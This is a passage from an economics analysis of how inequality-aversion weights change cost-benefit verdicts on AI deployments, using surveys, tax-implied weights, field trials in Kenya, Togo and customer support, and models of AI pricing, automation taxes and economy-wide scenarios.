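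This calculation assumes that well-being doubles when income quadruples, but life satisfaction may differ much less between the two groups. If the losers averaged 7 and the winners 8, a γ of 0.48 would raise the losers' relative weight by less than 7 per cent. Most of the weight would then come from η, and even a γ of 2.5 wouldn't reverse a favourable verdict at η = 0.5.

### Choices with real money

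In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) replaced hypothetical policies with payments to real people in a study of about 4,000 Americans. In the main version, each participant saw the after-tax incomes of two strangers, such as $70,000 and $170,000, who had each received $1,500. The participant then made a series of choices between moving $500 from the richer person to the poorer one and another change, such as taking $1,250 from the richer person and giving the poorer one $750. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision.

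Someone who is indifferent between these two options thinks an extra $250 for the poorer person is worth an extra $750 from the richer one, so the richer person's dollar has a third of the weight. Capozza and Srinivasan estimated weights for incomes from $8,000 to $500,000 by finding the point of indifference for several pairs.

The researchers recommend values of ε between 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.6, a dollar to someone with twice another person's income counts for about two thirds as much as a dollar to that other person, and the AI service passes the equity-weighted test by about $70,000. About 65 per cent of participants gave more weight to poorer people, and a similar share, 67 per cent, said they wanted more redistribution than the government already provides.

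These values are near those from transfer questions, although the experiment avoids some of their problems. It doesn't mention the government, so distrust of public spending should matter less. But the opening choice is between moving $500 and moving $1,000, and someone who thinks $500 is a generous enough gift would appear to favour the rich. Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) plan a further round that replaces the $500 transfer with the option of changing nothing, varies the first question, and tests the same people again after four weeks to see whether their answers are stable.

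### Weights implied by taxes and past programmes

Economists can also infer weights from what governments do. *Inverse-optimum weights* are the distributional weights that would make an existing tax system the best one available. The method starts by supposing the government gives an extra dollar to everyone at a certain income. Each payment costs the government a dollar, plus or minus any change in tax revenue as people work more or less in response.

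Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving an extra dollar to people on $25,000 costs the government $1.10 because some of them work less. Giving a dollar to people on $100,000 through a lower tax rate costs $0.60 because they earn more and pay tax on the extra earnings. A government that valued both dollars equally would get more for its money by cutting taxes on the richer group. If it has chosen the best system by its own standards, it must therefore value the poorer group's dollar about 1.83 times as much (1.10 / 0.60). In general, the weight such a government places on a group's dollar is proportional to the cost of giving that group one more dollar.

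Hendren (2014), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, applied this method to American tax returns from 2012 and found that a dollar to the poor should have 1.5 to 2 times the weight of a dollar to the rich. The AI service would pass with these weights, because it fails only if the losers' relative weight is above 3. Capozza and Srinivasan report that their survey weights fall with income 3 to 6 times as steeply as the weights implied by American income taxes. Those taxes therefore imply an ε of about 0.1, while American transfer programmes imply about 0.27.

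The next table applies the income-based estimates to the AI service, with totals in dollars to a person on $100,000.

| Method | ε | Relative weight on losses | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American income taxes | 0.1 | 1.15 | +$185,000 |
| American transfer programmes | 0.27 | 1.45 | +$155,000 |
| Transfer questions | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.15 to 2 | +$185,000 to +$100,000 |
| Capozza and Srinivasan | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 2.3 | +$148,000 to +$70,000 |
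| Society questions | 1 to 3 | 4 to 64 | −$100,000 to −$6.1 million |

Inverse-optimum weights are inferred from a tax system, which may not reflect anyone's considered values. Lobbyists influence it, politicians make mistakes, and old rules survive after public opinion has changed. Capozza and Srinivasan find that giving more influence to the views of high earners would account for 44 to 58 per cent of the gap between their survey weights and those implied by taxes. They also point out that the method can produce negative weights, which would imply that the government wanted some people to be poorer, and that its results depend heavily on assumptions about how much people change their earnings when taxes change. Lockwood and Weinzierl, who derived weights from American taxes in a similar way, are among the economists who have warned against using such weights to judge other policies.

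The same taxes can imply very different weights if we assume governments have a different goal. The OECD describes an approach that assumes governments want everyone to lose the same amount of well-being by paying tax. If well-being is the logarithm of income, this means taking the same percentage from everybody. Under this approach, a government that takes a higher percentage from the rich must have an ε above 1, which would reverse the conclusion about the AI service.

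Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, try to separate values from political influence. They assume each group has its own view of whose welfare matters, and the government combines these views according to each group's political power. They then estimate the groups' views and power from public debt and taxes on capital, consumption and labour. The approach makes the role of power explicit, but someone still has to decide how much power each group ought to have.

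Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight infer weights from who received priority in a past programme. Its designers may have favoured a group because they valued that group's welfare more, or because they expected the group to benefit more. To separate the two, the method uses machine learning to estimate how much each household gains, then finds the weights that best explain who got priority. If two households are ranked equally but one would gain twice as much, the ranking implicitly gives that household half the weight of the other.

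One study applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, but these households also benefited more from it. After accounting for this, the study found that the programme gave their welfare a lower weight than other households'. An agency could use this method to check whether its choices match its stated aims. But past programmes, like tax systems, are imperfect evidence of the right weights, because their designers may have used poor data or bowed to political pressure.

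### Whether public opinion should decide

Layard and Oparina hold, as Hammitt does, that the choice of weights is an ethical question with no scientific answer, but they think a democratic government needs to know what the public believes. A survey can establish that the median Briton's γ is about 0.5, but anyone who concludes that the government should use that value is also assuming that public opinion ought to settle the matter.

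That premise has some appeal, because a government has to use some weights and its officials have no special moral expertise. But Acland and Greenberg would leave the decision to officials who answer to voters. Those officials have to defend their choice and can lose office over it, while survey respondents answer in a few minutes and don't have to live with the results.

Using public opinion also requires a way to combine different opinions. Layard and Oparina prefer the median because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. This makes sense for a yes-or-no decision, since most people should object to the AI service exactly when the median ε is above 0.79. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. The mean implies more aversion to inequality than the median in Layard and Oparina's survey, but less in Cooper and colleagues' gambles. Manski (2025) argues in *What is the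 General Welfare?* that economists should specify welfare functions that reflect the variety of people's actual preferences. An appraisal could follow this advice by reporting what share of the public has an ε above the break-even value, though the share would still depend on the survey question.

Leaving confused respondents out of Layard and Oparina's survey would raise γ and, at η = 0.5, could reverse the conclusion in favour of the AI service. But people with more education found the questions clearer, so excluding everyone who struggled would reduce the influence of people with less education. Some of those who rated every step equally may also have meant it, as a utilitarian would. Explaining the task better would be fairer than discarding answers.

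Self-interest affects answers to some questions more than others. In Finland, about 40 per cent of people who would have received the transfer supported it, compared with 10 per cent of those who would have paid for it, but people's own wages had no significant effect on their choice between wage distributions. In Layard and Oparina's survey, γ was 0.14 among people who rated their own lives 10 out of 10, compared with 0.53 among those at 2 or below. Yet it was 0.54 among people with household incomes above £60,000 and 0.44 among those below £20,000, which we wouldn't expect if answers simply reflected self-interest. Asking people about strangers, as Capozza and Srinivasan do, removes their direct stake but not the influence of their own circumstances on what they think is fair.

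Surveys also leave out many of the people a deployment affects. Layard and Oparina found no significant differences between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and conclude that one set of weights would suit the whole UK. That doesn't show that people in other countries would accept the same weights. If the AI service's winners were British and its losers lived abroad, the winners' fellow citizens would decide, through a British survey, how much the losers' income should count.

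## Trials of AI advisers, assistants and aid targeting

The running example gives each group's income as well as its gain or loss. Studies of real AI systems often measure gains and losses but not household income, so an analyst who wants a weighted verdict has to make assumptions about income, and different assumptions can reverse the verdict.

### A business adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial of an AI adviser with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to use the adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. Over the next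 two months, the researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profits and combined the answers into one index of performance.

Otis and colleagues detected no effect on average. Their best estimate was a rise of 3 to 4 per cent, but they note that the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. The effect differed between owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial (low performers) and the rest (high performers). According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while high performers may have done over 15 per cent better.

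Later analysis found that low and high performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Low performers tended to cut prices and buy advertising, which can reduce profits if sales don't rise enough. High performers picked suggestions that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. An early draft had instead suggested that low performers asked about harder problems.

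To apply weights, suppose each low performer has an income of y and each high performer has r times as much. If incomes change by the same percentages as business results, each high performer gains 0.15 × r × y and each low performer loses 0.10 × y. The two groups are the same size, so gains are 1.5r times losses. The break-even parameter is therefore

ε = ln(1.5r) / ln r = 1 + ln 1.5 / ln r,

or about 1.37 if r is 3 and 1.58 if r is 2. The table shows the result for one owner from each group, if the low performer earns 10,000 shillings a month. Totals are in shillings to the high performer.

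| ε | High performer earns 30,000 | High performer earns 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3,500 | +2,000 |
| 1 | +1,500 | +1,000 |
| 1.3 | +330 | +540 |
| 1.4 | −160 | +360 |
| 1.61 | −1,360 | −50 |

At ε = 1, only percentage changes matter, so a 15 per cent gain outweighs a 10 per cent loss however far apart the incomes are. A wider income gap lowers the break-even ε, but it always stays above 1. Someone who rejects the adviser on these figures must therefore care more about a 1 per cent loss to a poorer owner than about a 1 per cent gain to a richer one. If r is 3, the adviser passes at the British distributional exponent of 1.3 and fails at the rescinded American value of 1.4.

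However, fixed weights are slightly inaccurate for income changes as large as 10 or 15 per cent. Applying the isoelastic function to incomes before and after these changes lowers the break-even values to about 1.23 and 1.35. The adviser still passes at ε = 1, but if r is 3 it also fails at the British exponent.

### How reliable the Kenyan verdict is

The evidence that low performers lost is stronger than the evidence that high performers gained. After correcting for multiple tests, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the adviser had no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for high performers includes a small loss. If they did lose, then both groups lost and the adviser reduces equity-weighted welfare at every ε.

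The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 2024 working paper put it at 8 per cent rather than nearly 10, which would raise the break-even value from 1.37 to 1.57 at r = 3. The confidence interval around the 8 per cent estimate runs from roughly 3 to 13 per cent, so with the gain held at 15 per cent, the break-even value could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.6.

The percentages may also overstate the high performers' gain in money relative to the low performers' loss. If r is 3, they imply that the gain was 4.5 times the loss. On the performance index, which puts both groups on the same scale, the gain (0.19 standard deviations) was only about twice the loss (0.09). If the index is the better guide to money, the break-even value of ε falls to 0.68 at r = 3 and 1.08 at r = 2, so the adviser could fail even at ε = 1. Separate estimates in shillings for each group would help to settle this.

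Business results also differ from household income. Suppose the low performer earns another 10,000 shillings from a second job, while the high performer has only the business. Their household incomes are then 20,000 and 30,000, and the break-even value rises from 1.37 to 3.7. If instead the high performer's household has another 30,000 shillings of income and the low performer's has no other income, the break-even value falls to 0.84. Business profits are the same in both cases, so the trial's profit data can't show which is closer to the truth.

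The trial also does not measure effects on customers. When a low performer cuts prices, customers keep part of the lost revenue, and some of them may be poorer than the owner. A full appraisal would include their gain, along with any sales that successful owners took from competitors.

The adviser was basic by today's standards. It combined a 2023 model with short instructions, and owners got about five minutes of training. Otis and colleagues think better instructions or more training might reduce or reverse the harm. If a new version halved the low performers' loss to 5 per cent and left the high performers' gain unchanged, the break-even ε at r = 3 would rise to 2. Offering the adviser only to high performers would pass at every ε on the trial's estimates, since nobody would lose, but it would not help the poorer owners.

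### An assistant for customer support

In other workplaces, AI has helped the weakest workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions from small American businesses for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines. An assistant built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

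The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced agents. The most skilled agents solved no more problems per hour than before, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best customer-service agents.

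The results probably differ from those in Kenya because the tasks differed. The assistant's developers had trained it on past support conversations, with extra weight on those of top performers, so a novice could do well by following its suggestions. The Kenyan owners had to choose from about two dozen suggestions of mixed quality, which rewarded good judgement. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) draw a similar distinction in their review of the evidence in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*. Less skilled people tend to gain more when the AI is good at the task, while more skilled people can gain more when users have to evaluate its output.

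Weighting seems to strengthen the case for the assistant if the weakest agents are also the poorest, though a worker who solves 30 per cent more problems doesn't necessarily earn 30 per cent more. As an invented example, suppose a novice earns $5,000 a year, the extra output is worth $1,500, and the company's owners have incomes of $100,000. At ε = 1, a dollar to the novice counts 20 times as much as a dollar to an owner.

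| What happens to pay | Novice gains | Owners gain | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pay rises in line with output | $1,500 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Only the bonus rises in line with output | $450 | $1,050 | $10,050 |
| Pay stays the same | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The unweighted gain is $1,500 in every row. Weighting raises the assistant's value only if the company passes some of the gain on to its workers.

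We don't know which row is closest to what happened, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay or changes in wages. The company generally paid agents by the hour, plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats handled per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's take-home pay, and the middle row assumes 30 per cent. Novices may have earned larger bonuses at first, since agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. But the company could have offset this by raising its targets.

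Workers benefited in other ways, as customers became more polite and fewer new agents quit. Customers also benefited, because chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average. Top agents supplied many of the conversations that made the assistant useful, but their productivity barely changed, so bonuses tied to output would have given them little extra.

The study also can't show whether the company later hired fewer people. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experiments which give workers an AI tool miss the jobs that employers cut or never create because of AI. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, adds that AI could narrow wage gaps between workers while widening the gap between workers and owners. An appraisal that counted only workers would miss the widening gap with owners.

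### Choosing who gets cash aid in Togo

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo used machine learning to decide who should receive cash. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped the government extend Novissi, an emergency programme, to the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. The budget covered 29 per cent of the people who registered there, and the government had no up-to-date records of who was poorest.

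The researchers surveyed 8,915 phone users and estimated each person's consumption from answers about their household and possessions. They then trained a model to predict these estimates from phone records, including when people made calls and how they used mobile money. The table shows how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have left out.

| Method | Share of the poorest left out |
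|---|---|
| Model using phone records | 53% |
| Farm workers first | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% |
| Informal workers, as in Novissi's first phase | 78% |

The model was the best method available, but it missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach. In a simulated nationwide programme it missed 50 per cent, slightly more than would have been missed by giving priority to farm workers. A comprehensive survey of household circumstances could have cut this to 37 per cent, but Togo had no such survey.

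An unweighted sum is no higher when payments go to poorer people, so Aiken and colleagues applied the isoelastic function, with a curvature of 3, to each person's consumption plus any payment. An extra dollar then counts eight times as much for one person as for another who consumes twice as much. The phone model produced the highest welfare in the rural programme, but in the nationwide simulation it did about as well as choosing the poorest areas.

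An η of 3 is far above the official values, so the next table shows how the average value of a dollar of aid depends on η. The calculations assume that the poorest 29 per cent consume half as much as everyone else, and that a dollar to someone outside that group is worth 1.

| η | Equal payment to everyone | Poorest prefectures | Phone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
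| 3 | 3.03 | 3.73 | 4.29 |

The phone model does best at any positive η, but η affects how much the model is worth. Compared with paying people in the poorest prefectures, it would justify spending up to about 5 per cent of the budget on targeting if η = 1 and 13 per cent if η = 3, or roughly $220,000 and $520,000 of the programme's $4 million. Unlike the researchers' own calculation, this simple one ignores that each extra dollar does less good as payments get larger.

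Both calculations leave out people without phones, who couldn't receive Novissi payments under any of these methods. In rural areas, 71 per cent of men but only 33 per cent of women owned a phone. Households that gave surveyors a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for those that didn't. At η = 3, a dollar to someone at the lower average counts about three times as much as a dollar to someone at the higher average. The researchers found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that comparison covers only households with active phones.

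Using a model or phone records that were about 18 months old reduced the share of payments going to the poorest by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the model had gained over choosing poor areas. A government that wants the benefit to last therefore has to keep paying for new surveys.

### Measuring income and tracing the gains

Some recent studies compare people by education, which is only a rough guide to income. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without AI. Leigh reports that AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people.

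Surveys that do ask about income suggest that richer people benefit more. *Who Benefits from AI?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports Census Bureau figures for Americans who have used AI. Among those earning more than $150,000, 53 per cent say it makes them more productive, compared with 30 per cent of those earning less than $25,000. These figures are self-reported and don't measure changes in income. Stanford (2026) describes research showing that younger, higher-income households use ChatGPT to get things done faster and spend the time they save on leisure, a gain that wouldn't appear in income data.

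The experiment and the surveys can both be right, because an experiment gives everyone in the AI group the same access, while outside the experiment people decide whether and how to use AI. Suppose AI raises the income of poorer users by 30 per cent and of richer users by 15 per cent, but only a fifth of poorer people use it, compared with three fifths of richer people. Average income then rises by 6 per cent in the poorer group and 9 per cent in the richer one. An evaluator needs to know both the effect on users and what share of each income group uses AI.

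Trials could provide much of the necessary data by recording household income before and after the intervention. Researchers could then apply the isoelastic function to each participant's final income and compare the averages of the two randomly assigned groups. This would estimate the weighted effect without dividing people into high and low performers. Results by starting income would still help show who needs protection or compensation.

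Monthly profits are a poor substitute for household income in this calculation. Otis and colleagues also analysed their data with a function similar to a logarithm and got their weakest results. They considered these results misleading because the function exaggerates differences between values near zero. A weighted analysis at ε = 1 or above has the same problem. A shop that makes almost nothing in one month would dominate the result, although the owner's family may be living on savings or someone else's wages. Household spending over a year would better measure how well off the family is.

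Evaluators also have to trace gains that go to people outside the trial. For a workplace assistant, they need data on wages, bonuses and hours, on what the employer pays for the software, and on whether customers pay lower prices. Any remaining profit goes to shareholders, so its weight depends on their incomes.

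## AI that replaces workers

The Kenyan business owners and the customer-support agents kept their jobs and used AI to do them. When an AI does a job by itself, the gains and losses also reach people who never use it. Buyers pay less for the work, while the people who used to do it earn less or have to find other work. How the gains compare with the losses depends partly on what the AI's owner charges.

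### Pricing an AI that halves the cost of a job

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what a firm that cares about society as well as profit should charge for AI that replaces workers. They imagine a monopolist whose AI does an occupation's work without human help, at half the cost of a worker. If the job used to pay $20 an hour, the AI costs $10 an hour to run. Buyers can't tell the AI's work from a person's, so whatever the firm charges per hour also becomes the workers' wage.

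The best price follows from a rule that economists call Lerner's rule, which Lehr and Restrepo extend to firms with several aims:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε_d

P is the price and MC is the cost of supplying one more hour. The elasticity of demand, ε_d, is the percentage by which the firm's sales fall when it raises its price by 1 per cent. It has nothing to do with the inequality-aversion parameter ε. M sums up the firm's aims. It equals 1 for a firm that only wants profit and 0 for a firm that sells at cost. In simplified notation,

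M = 1 − μ + μG(n/q) + λS(n/q),

where n is the number of hours that people work in the occupation and q is the number of hours of work the AI supplies. The four parts are:

- Profit, the 1 at the start.
- Efficiency, −μ. This lowers the price, because more buyers then benefit from the AI. The value of μ is what a dollar to an average household is worth to the firm, compared with a dollar of profit.
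- Distribution, μG(n/q). G is the extra weight on a dollar to the occupation's workers, compared with a dollar to the average household. It is positive if the workers are poor and negative if they are rich.
- Stability, λS(n/q). This raises the price to protect wages. S is larger for people who earn less, and λ measures how much the firm dislikes cutting anyone's wage.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, using census survey data from 2017 to 2021. They set μ and λ to 0.5 for firms that have those aims and take the distributional weights from the American tax system. The table shows the resulting markups over cost.

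| What the firm cares about | Low-paid jobs, at first | High-paid jobs, at first | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and efficiency | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, efficiency and distribution | 15.1% | 14% | 20% |
| All four | 33% | 15% | 20% |

On the $20 job, the profit-maximizing firm charges about $13.20 an hour. The utilitarian firm in the second row charges $11.50, and adding distributional weights raises that price by one cent.

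The next table shows who gains and loses on the $20 job, and how much, for each hour people worked before the AI arrived. It uses the paper's demand curve, on which a 1 per cent price cut raises the total amount of work bought by about 3 per cent.

| Price per hour | Buyers gain | Firm's profit | Workers lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 (cost) | $30.00 | $0 | $10.00 | +$20.00 |
| $11.50 | $20.25 | $6.39 | $8.50 | +$18.14 |
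| $13.20 | $12.96 | $7.93 | $6.80 | +$14.09 |

Raising the price from $11.50 to $13.20 saves workers $1.70 and adds $1.54 to profit, but costs buyers $7.29. Raising the price is an expensive way to help workers because buyers pay the higher price for every hour, and the AI supplies most of those hours.

### Why distributional weights hardly change the price

A high price could still be justified if the workers were much poorer than the buyers, but Lehr and Restrepo find that low-paid workers often don't live in poor households. Cashiers are among the worst-paid 5 per cent of occupations, yet their households range from the very poorest to about the 70th percentile of income, with the average at the 42nd. Many cashiers presumably live with someone who earns more. Many of the poorest households have no wages, so protecting wages doesn't help them. An extra dollar to workers in the worst-paid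 jobs is worth only about one cent more than a dollar to the average household.

Household income distinguishes high-paid workers more clearly than low-paid ones. The average economist's household is at the 90th percentile of income, and a dollar to workers in the best-paid jobs is worth about 12 cents less than average. Weighting therefore does more to encourage cheap AI that competes with economists than to discourage cheap AI that competes with cashiers.

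The other reason is the n/q in the formula. As the AI supplies more of the work, a price cut benefits buyers on more hours, while the number of hours people work doesn't grow. An earlier version of the paper, *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), repeats the calculation for an AI that costs only 20 per cent as much as labour, and distribution and stability then matter even less.

Lehr and Restrepo also try weights ten times as strong. The markup rises by about one percentage point for the lowest-paid jobs and falls to half of what a utilitarian firm would charge for the highest-paid jobs.

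This test is weaker than it sounds, because the original weights count a dollar to the poorest households only about 1.6 times as much as a dollar to the richest. Multiplying the differences from the average by ten raises the weight on the poorest to about 1.5 times the average and makes the weight on the richest negative, so the firm would pay to make them poorer. By comparison, HM Treasury's exponent of 1.3 gives the losers in the running example about six times the winners' weight. The original weights come from Lockwood and Weinzierl, who are among the economists warning against this kind of use.

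Steeper weights wouldn't necessarily favour a higher price, though. They would also give more weight to what poor buyers, including people without jobs, gain when the AI makes things cheaper.

### Weight on anyone's loss

Stability has a much larger effect than distribution. Adding it to the other three aims raises the initial markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers from about 15 to 33 per cent. A firm that cared only about profit and stability would at first charge more than one that cared only about profit.

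The stability term penalises every percentage cut in a worker's pay below its previous level, whether or not the worker is poor, so economists as well as cashiers get some protection. Lehr and Restrepo suggest several reasons a firm might include this term. People may mind a pay cut more than they enjoy lower prices, they may value the status that comes with their wage, or the firm may want to avoid public anger. The economist Max Corden described a similar principle in 1974, under which governments avoid large cuts in any group's income.

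The AI service in the running example fails by $100,000 if losses count four times as much as gains for everybody, and it fails by the same amount at ε = 1. If the incomes are swapped, so that the poorer group gains and the richer group loses, the service still fails under the loss-averse weighting but passes by $1.1 million at ε = 1. Someone who objects to AI because it destroys established livelihoods may therefore oppose a service that an inequality-averse person would welcome.

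A percentage penalty resembles ε = 1 in that equal percentage cuts count equally. But the stability term leaves out both what the same worker saves as a buyer and the gains to poor people who had no wage to lose.

The case for protecting the old wage weakens as workers move to other jobs and new workers avoid the occupation. Lehr and Restrepo assume that people leave at a rate of 4 per cent a year, so half of the original hours would remain after about 17 years. They use a century as the long run. The short run, in which stability matters, could last for the rest of most affected workers' careers.

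### Large losses and poorer workers

The pricing rule uses fixed weights, although the pay cuts are large. Even the profit-maximising price lowers the $20 wage by about a third. If the AI cost 20 per cent as much as labour, the same firm would push the wage below $6. A household that loses this much becomes poorer, so its weight should rise.

At a price of $13.20, buyers purchase about 3.5 hours of work for each hour that people supply. For each of those human hours, raising the price by one cent costs buyers about 3.5 cents and gives workers one cent. Profit hardly changes, because the firm has already chosen the most profitable price. Concern for workers can therefore justify the full monopoly price only if a dollar to them counts about 3.5 times as much as a dollar to buyers.

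Suppose a household lives entirely on the $20 job and starts with an average weight. When its wage falls to $13.20, its weight rises to about 1.5 times the average at ε = 1, 2.3 times at ε = 2 and 3.5 times at ε = 3. The break-even ε is therefore about 3, well above the official values of 1 to 1.4. A lower AI price doesn't change this result, because although it increases both the hours that buyers purchase and the household's weight, the hours grow faster when ε is below 3.

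But if the household started with half the buyers' income, its weight would reach 3.5 times theirs at an ε of only 1.1. The recommendation for low prices depends heavily on the evidence about which households low-paid workers live in. It would be weaker for an occupation whose workers were mostly the only earners in poor households, or in a country where household income followed individual wages more closely. Lehr and Restrepo found that the American occupations most exposed to AI don't have unusually poor workers.

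Two simplifications probably make cheap AI look better than it is. In the model, every household buys the same amount of what the AI produces, so a price cut saves poor and rich households the same number of dollars. If richer households bought more, they would get more of the benefit. The model also has no unemployment, so people keep working at a lower wage until they move to another job. Someone who would lose the whole $20, rather than $6.80 of it, has a stronger claim to protection, though a slightly higher AI price might not save the job.

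The pricing rule also assumes that the AI will be deployed. On the $20 job, the combined gains of buyers and the firm are about three times the workers' losses at each of the three prices, the same ratio as in the running example. If everyone who gained had four times the workers' income, deployment would reduce weighted welfare at any ε above about 0.8, whatever the price. With workers' losses weighted four times as heavily as the gains, the total would be −$10.00 if the firm sold at cost and −$6.31 at the monopoly price, so it would be best not to deploy the AI. Lehr and Restrepo exclude such cases by assuming that the AI is productive enough to justify using it. That assumption is reasonable for American household incomes, which give workers and buyers nearly equal weights.

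### When a tax on automation helps

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that taxing AI to protect workers is usually a mistake, while several other economists find that a tax on automation is optimal. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2019) find that concern about inequality justifies some tax on robots when a government can tax firms that use a new technology but can't individually compensate each person who loses from it. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also find that such a tax can be justified on distributional grounds.

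The disagreement comes mostly from the starting price. In Costinot and Werning's model, the economy is efficient before the tax, which corresponds to selling the AI at its $10 cost. Raising that price by 10 cents costs buyers 79 cents for each hour people worked before the AI arrived. The government collects 68 cents and workers gain 10, so the total falls by only about one cent, and even a slight preference for the workers makes a small tax worthwhile. At the monopoly price of $13.20, another 10-cent rise lowers the total by about 25 cents, because the price is already far above cost and buyers have cut back.

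Even in an efficient economy, the best tax on robots is small. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports Costinot and Werning's estimate of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, given current American income taxes. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality rises. Like Lehr and Restrepo, they explain that the cost of discouraging a technology grows with its use, while the benefit to workers from slightly raising its price does not.

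Lehr and Restrepo calculate what a government would do if it could control the supply of AI but had no other policies. If it were equally concerned with welfare and stability, it would start with a tax of about 7 per cent on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 per cent on AI that replaces the highest-paid. Nearly all of the 7 per cent comes from the concern for stability, since the distributional weights alone would justify less than 0.1 per cent.

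Competition between AI firms therefore changes the advice. On the paper's formula, five equal competitors that cared only about profit would charge a markup of about 6 per cent. That is slightly less than the government in this example would want for low-paid jobs, so a small tax on the AI replacing them would be justified. With one dominant supplier, the price would already be too high. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and a case against taxing AI suits an AI company, although a case for giving up monopoly profits does not.)

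*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes that a proportional tax on profits gives a firm no reason to automate less. In the table for the $20 job, a 50 per cent tax would cut profit from $7.93 to $3.97 at the higher price and from $6.39 to $3.20 at the lower one, so the firm would still choose the higher price. The tax would raise money that the government could give to workers, but only a charge on each use of AI would change how much firms use it.

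Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, question whether a high AI price protects workers. In their main model, a country imports AI from a foreign monopolist, and each firm either switches to AI completely or doesn't use it. Once firms have switched, a moderately higher AI price raises the prices everyone pays but doesn't make firms rehire anyone. Fees for access to the AI also lead to fewer firms and less variety. Displaced workers can lose both when the AI pushes them into worse-paid work and when its owner raises the price.

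This model differs from Lehr and Restrepo's in how people compete with AI. A high AI price supports wages if employers can easily switch back to people for some of the work, but it mostly raises the price of goods if they have reorganised around the AI. In the second case, even a firm or government that cares only about workers should want a low AI price. An evaluator who counts only the importing country's residents has a further reason to want one, because the monopolist's profits go abroad.

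### Three scenarios for a whole economy

A model of one occupation can treat most people's income as fixed, but if AI replaces much of a country's office work at once, wages and profits change throughout the economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, simulates these changes for the United States up to 2030.

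The paper divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, 62.4 per cent of the total, do management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI can automate their tasks or make them more productive. The rest, such as electricians and drivers, do work that AI doesn't affect directly. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for new ones, mostly in the other group. Their search takes time, and wages adjust slowly, so unemployment rises.

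The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces people. In the extreme scenario, firms use AI for 30 per cent of all tasks by 2030, 90 per cent of that use is automation, and no new tasks appear for people. The table compares each scenario with an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
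| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, capital owners receive nearly all of the increase in GDP. Total labour income hardly changes, but income equal to about 12 per cent of what GDP would be without AI shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 per cent less, because their wages fall and about a fifth of their jobs disappear.

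Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent better off. The scenario therefore passes the compensation test by a wide margin, but they note that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

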